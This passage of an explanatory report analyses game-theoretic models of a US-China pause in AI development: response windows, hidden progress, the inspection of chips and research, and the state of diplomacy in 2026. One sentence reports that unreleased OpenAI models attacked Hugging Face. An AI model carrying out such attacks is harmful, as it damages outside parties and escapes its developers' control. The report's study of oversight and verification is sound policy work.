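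Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable. Both countries will then pay more for inspections and gain less by cheating. The benefit disappears if verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%. In the model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so a pause on adding chips would stop it from shrinking. Such a pause would cost far more than a pause in training, because customers need new chips too.

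### What the model implies about dominance and parity

Both sides of the dispute can find support here. A capability lead gives the leader time to respond to cheating, as Anthropic's view suggests. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, an agreement can start only if the lead is at least 11.6 months over a rival with equal compute, or 4.9 months over a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute. For a rival with one-seventh of the leader's compute, roughly China's position, the same formula gives a minimum lead of about 3.5 months. Diffusion would raise that minimum because it helps the follower catch up.

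But, as in the parity argument, a leader that expects to win the race also leaves the follower with less to gain from the agreement. If the leader expects 60% of the control that comes with winning, the agreement lasts less than three months. So a lead helps most when it gives the leader time to respond without convincing either side that the leader would win.

The leader could also offer the follower something, as the nuclear powers did in 1968. Trade concessions would make the pause more valuable to the follower without speeding up its AI research. Extra chips would be a poor choice, because they would shorten its catch-up time.

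Gan chose most of the inputs for illustration. The six-month lead and the main takeoff figures in Gan's other models come from the AI Futures Project. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control, and assumes the price of monitoring. Gan also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may last only until month 12.4.

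Being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss in the model. In the main example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still finish the takeoff first, so the follower would gain little by cheating if all that mattered was who finished first.

A high risk of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. The example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but in Gan's simulation of the race the chance is 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. The dates are therefore much less reliable than the general result that growing compute shortens the time to respond.

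### Domestic rules when the rival keeps racing

Without an agreement, rules that make the leader's own development safer can raise the risk for the world. Gan compares several, with the follower always racing unless it has agreed to pause:

| Policy | Risk from the leader alone | Total risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Total risk if both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 75% | 80% | 99% |
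| Ceiling on the leader's monthly risk | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| Leader's research must use older models | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| Leader spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | – | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | – | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | – | 7% | 79% |

The two rules that raise the total both slow the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous models with fewer precautions. A fixed limit on capability research does better because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff. Amodei's proposed waiting period resembles the rule about older models, so a government considering it should also estimate how quickly Chinese developers would catch up.

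The warning depends on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by disabling its project. If both countries continue to the end, the total risk is 99% without limits, and neither rule makes it worse. In that case, even a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% risk, mostly because the follower does less effective safety research. An agreement would need to cover both the pause and what happens after it.

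### Progress that rivals can't see

Gan's response window assumes that each country can find out what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine what happens when it can't. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the better company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. The two economists think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

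When companies can see each other's progress, whether they race depends on the danger. If the danger is low, they race. At an intermediate level, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If the danger is high enough, keeping to the safe pace is stable, but a permanent race is not. Faster safety progress also makes restraint easier to sustain, which is another reason to fund safety research before negotiating.

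Secrecy matters most at the intermediate level. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and a company can hide a new AI system for six months. If it races during that time, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead. The companies will keep to the safe pace only if the hidden period is short enough. With one set of the model's inputs, raising the danger by half means the agreement can hold with a hidden period about seven times as long.

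Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside companies, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could shorten the hidden period. Their model may understate the need for such evaluators because it treats a hidden system as harmless until its release, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

Great danger encourages restraint in this model but can undermine it in Gan's. Here, a company may hold back because racing would endanger its own profits, even if its rival never retaliates. In Gan's model, countries rely on the threat to resume racing if the other cheats, which is hard to believe if the race would probably kill everyone. Persuading governments of the danger should therefore make them more willing to pause, but it may make them less willing to punish a cheater.

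### What inspectors would have to check

Barnett describes what governments would have to track to enforce a halt, and Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. The main tasks are:

| What to check | How inspectors could do it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Move large clusters into declared data centres and count them | Smuggled chips and secret military sites |
| New chips | Track output at the few factories that make them | Production may spread to more places |
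| Training runs | Monitor hardware to tell training from ordinary use | Each side must trust the monitors |
| Research | Station auditors in companies, review code and interview researchers | Small experiments leave few traces |

If neither government trusted the monitors, each could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm they were off. This would be convincing, but it would also cut customers off from the AI they already use.

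Some of these methods have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The SEC, a US financial regulator, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets countries request short-notice inspections of any facility, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no country has ever requested one. A right to inspect may do little if using it would cause a diplomatic crisis.

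Research would be the hardest to police. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough that others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. If AI systems did the research, recruitment would no longer reveal the project, because a country could copy the systems and run them in secret.

Inspections can also expose military or commercial secrets. Gan acknowledges that the model's price of monitoring leaves out this risk, so a real agreement might not last as long as the example suggests. An AI system might reduce the risk by reviewing a company's code and reporting only violations, but both countries would have to trust it. IFP wants the US government and industry to start developing verification tools now, including a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify.

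### Where diplomacy stands

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to a regular dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

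The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe it in nearly the same words, except that the Americans say "super intelligence" where the Chinese say AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments will speed up work on communications in a military crisis.

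The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't say who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack. It wouldn't limit development or let anyone inspect a data centre, so China could accept it without agreeing to stay behind.

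On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that people must always stay in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham plans to pursue it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The principle is easy to endorse, and the compact's effect will depend on whether the independent checks apply to models that companies haven't released.

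The AI Futures Project's Plan A is far more ambitious. As Gan summarizes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent.

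The pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Plan A would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on new chips or some other way to keep the response window open. The years between the agreement and the pause would give governments time to develop these. But Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and the verification system for a long pause doesn't exist yet.

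### What other countries can contribute

Countries without frontier developers can affect several of these conditions. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply equipment, chips or memory that inspectors would need to track. Countries that host foreign data centres, such as Malaysia, could count the chips there and report how companies use them. Barnett warns that if enough chips or researchers moved to countries that refused to join an agreement, neither the United States nor China could be confident that the other was complying.

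Other countries could also supply inspectors whom both sides would trust more easily. IFP recommends that national AI institutes work together on verification and on guidelines for automated AI research. Britain's institute already has experience with unreleased models, though China might see a close American ally as partisan. Singapore or Switzerland might be more acceptable, but they would have to train inspectors. During the Cold War, Finland and Austria hosted the SALT talks, though neither country had nuclear missiles. A host for AI talks could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which Scher suggests would encourage people to report secret projects.
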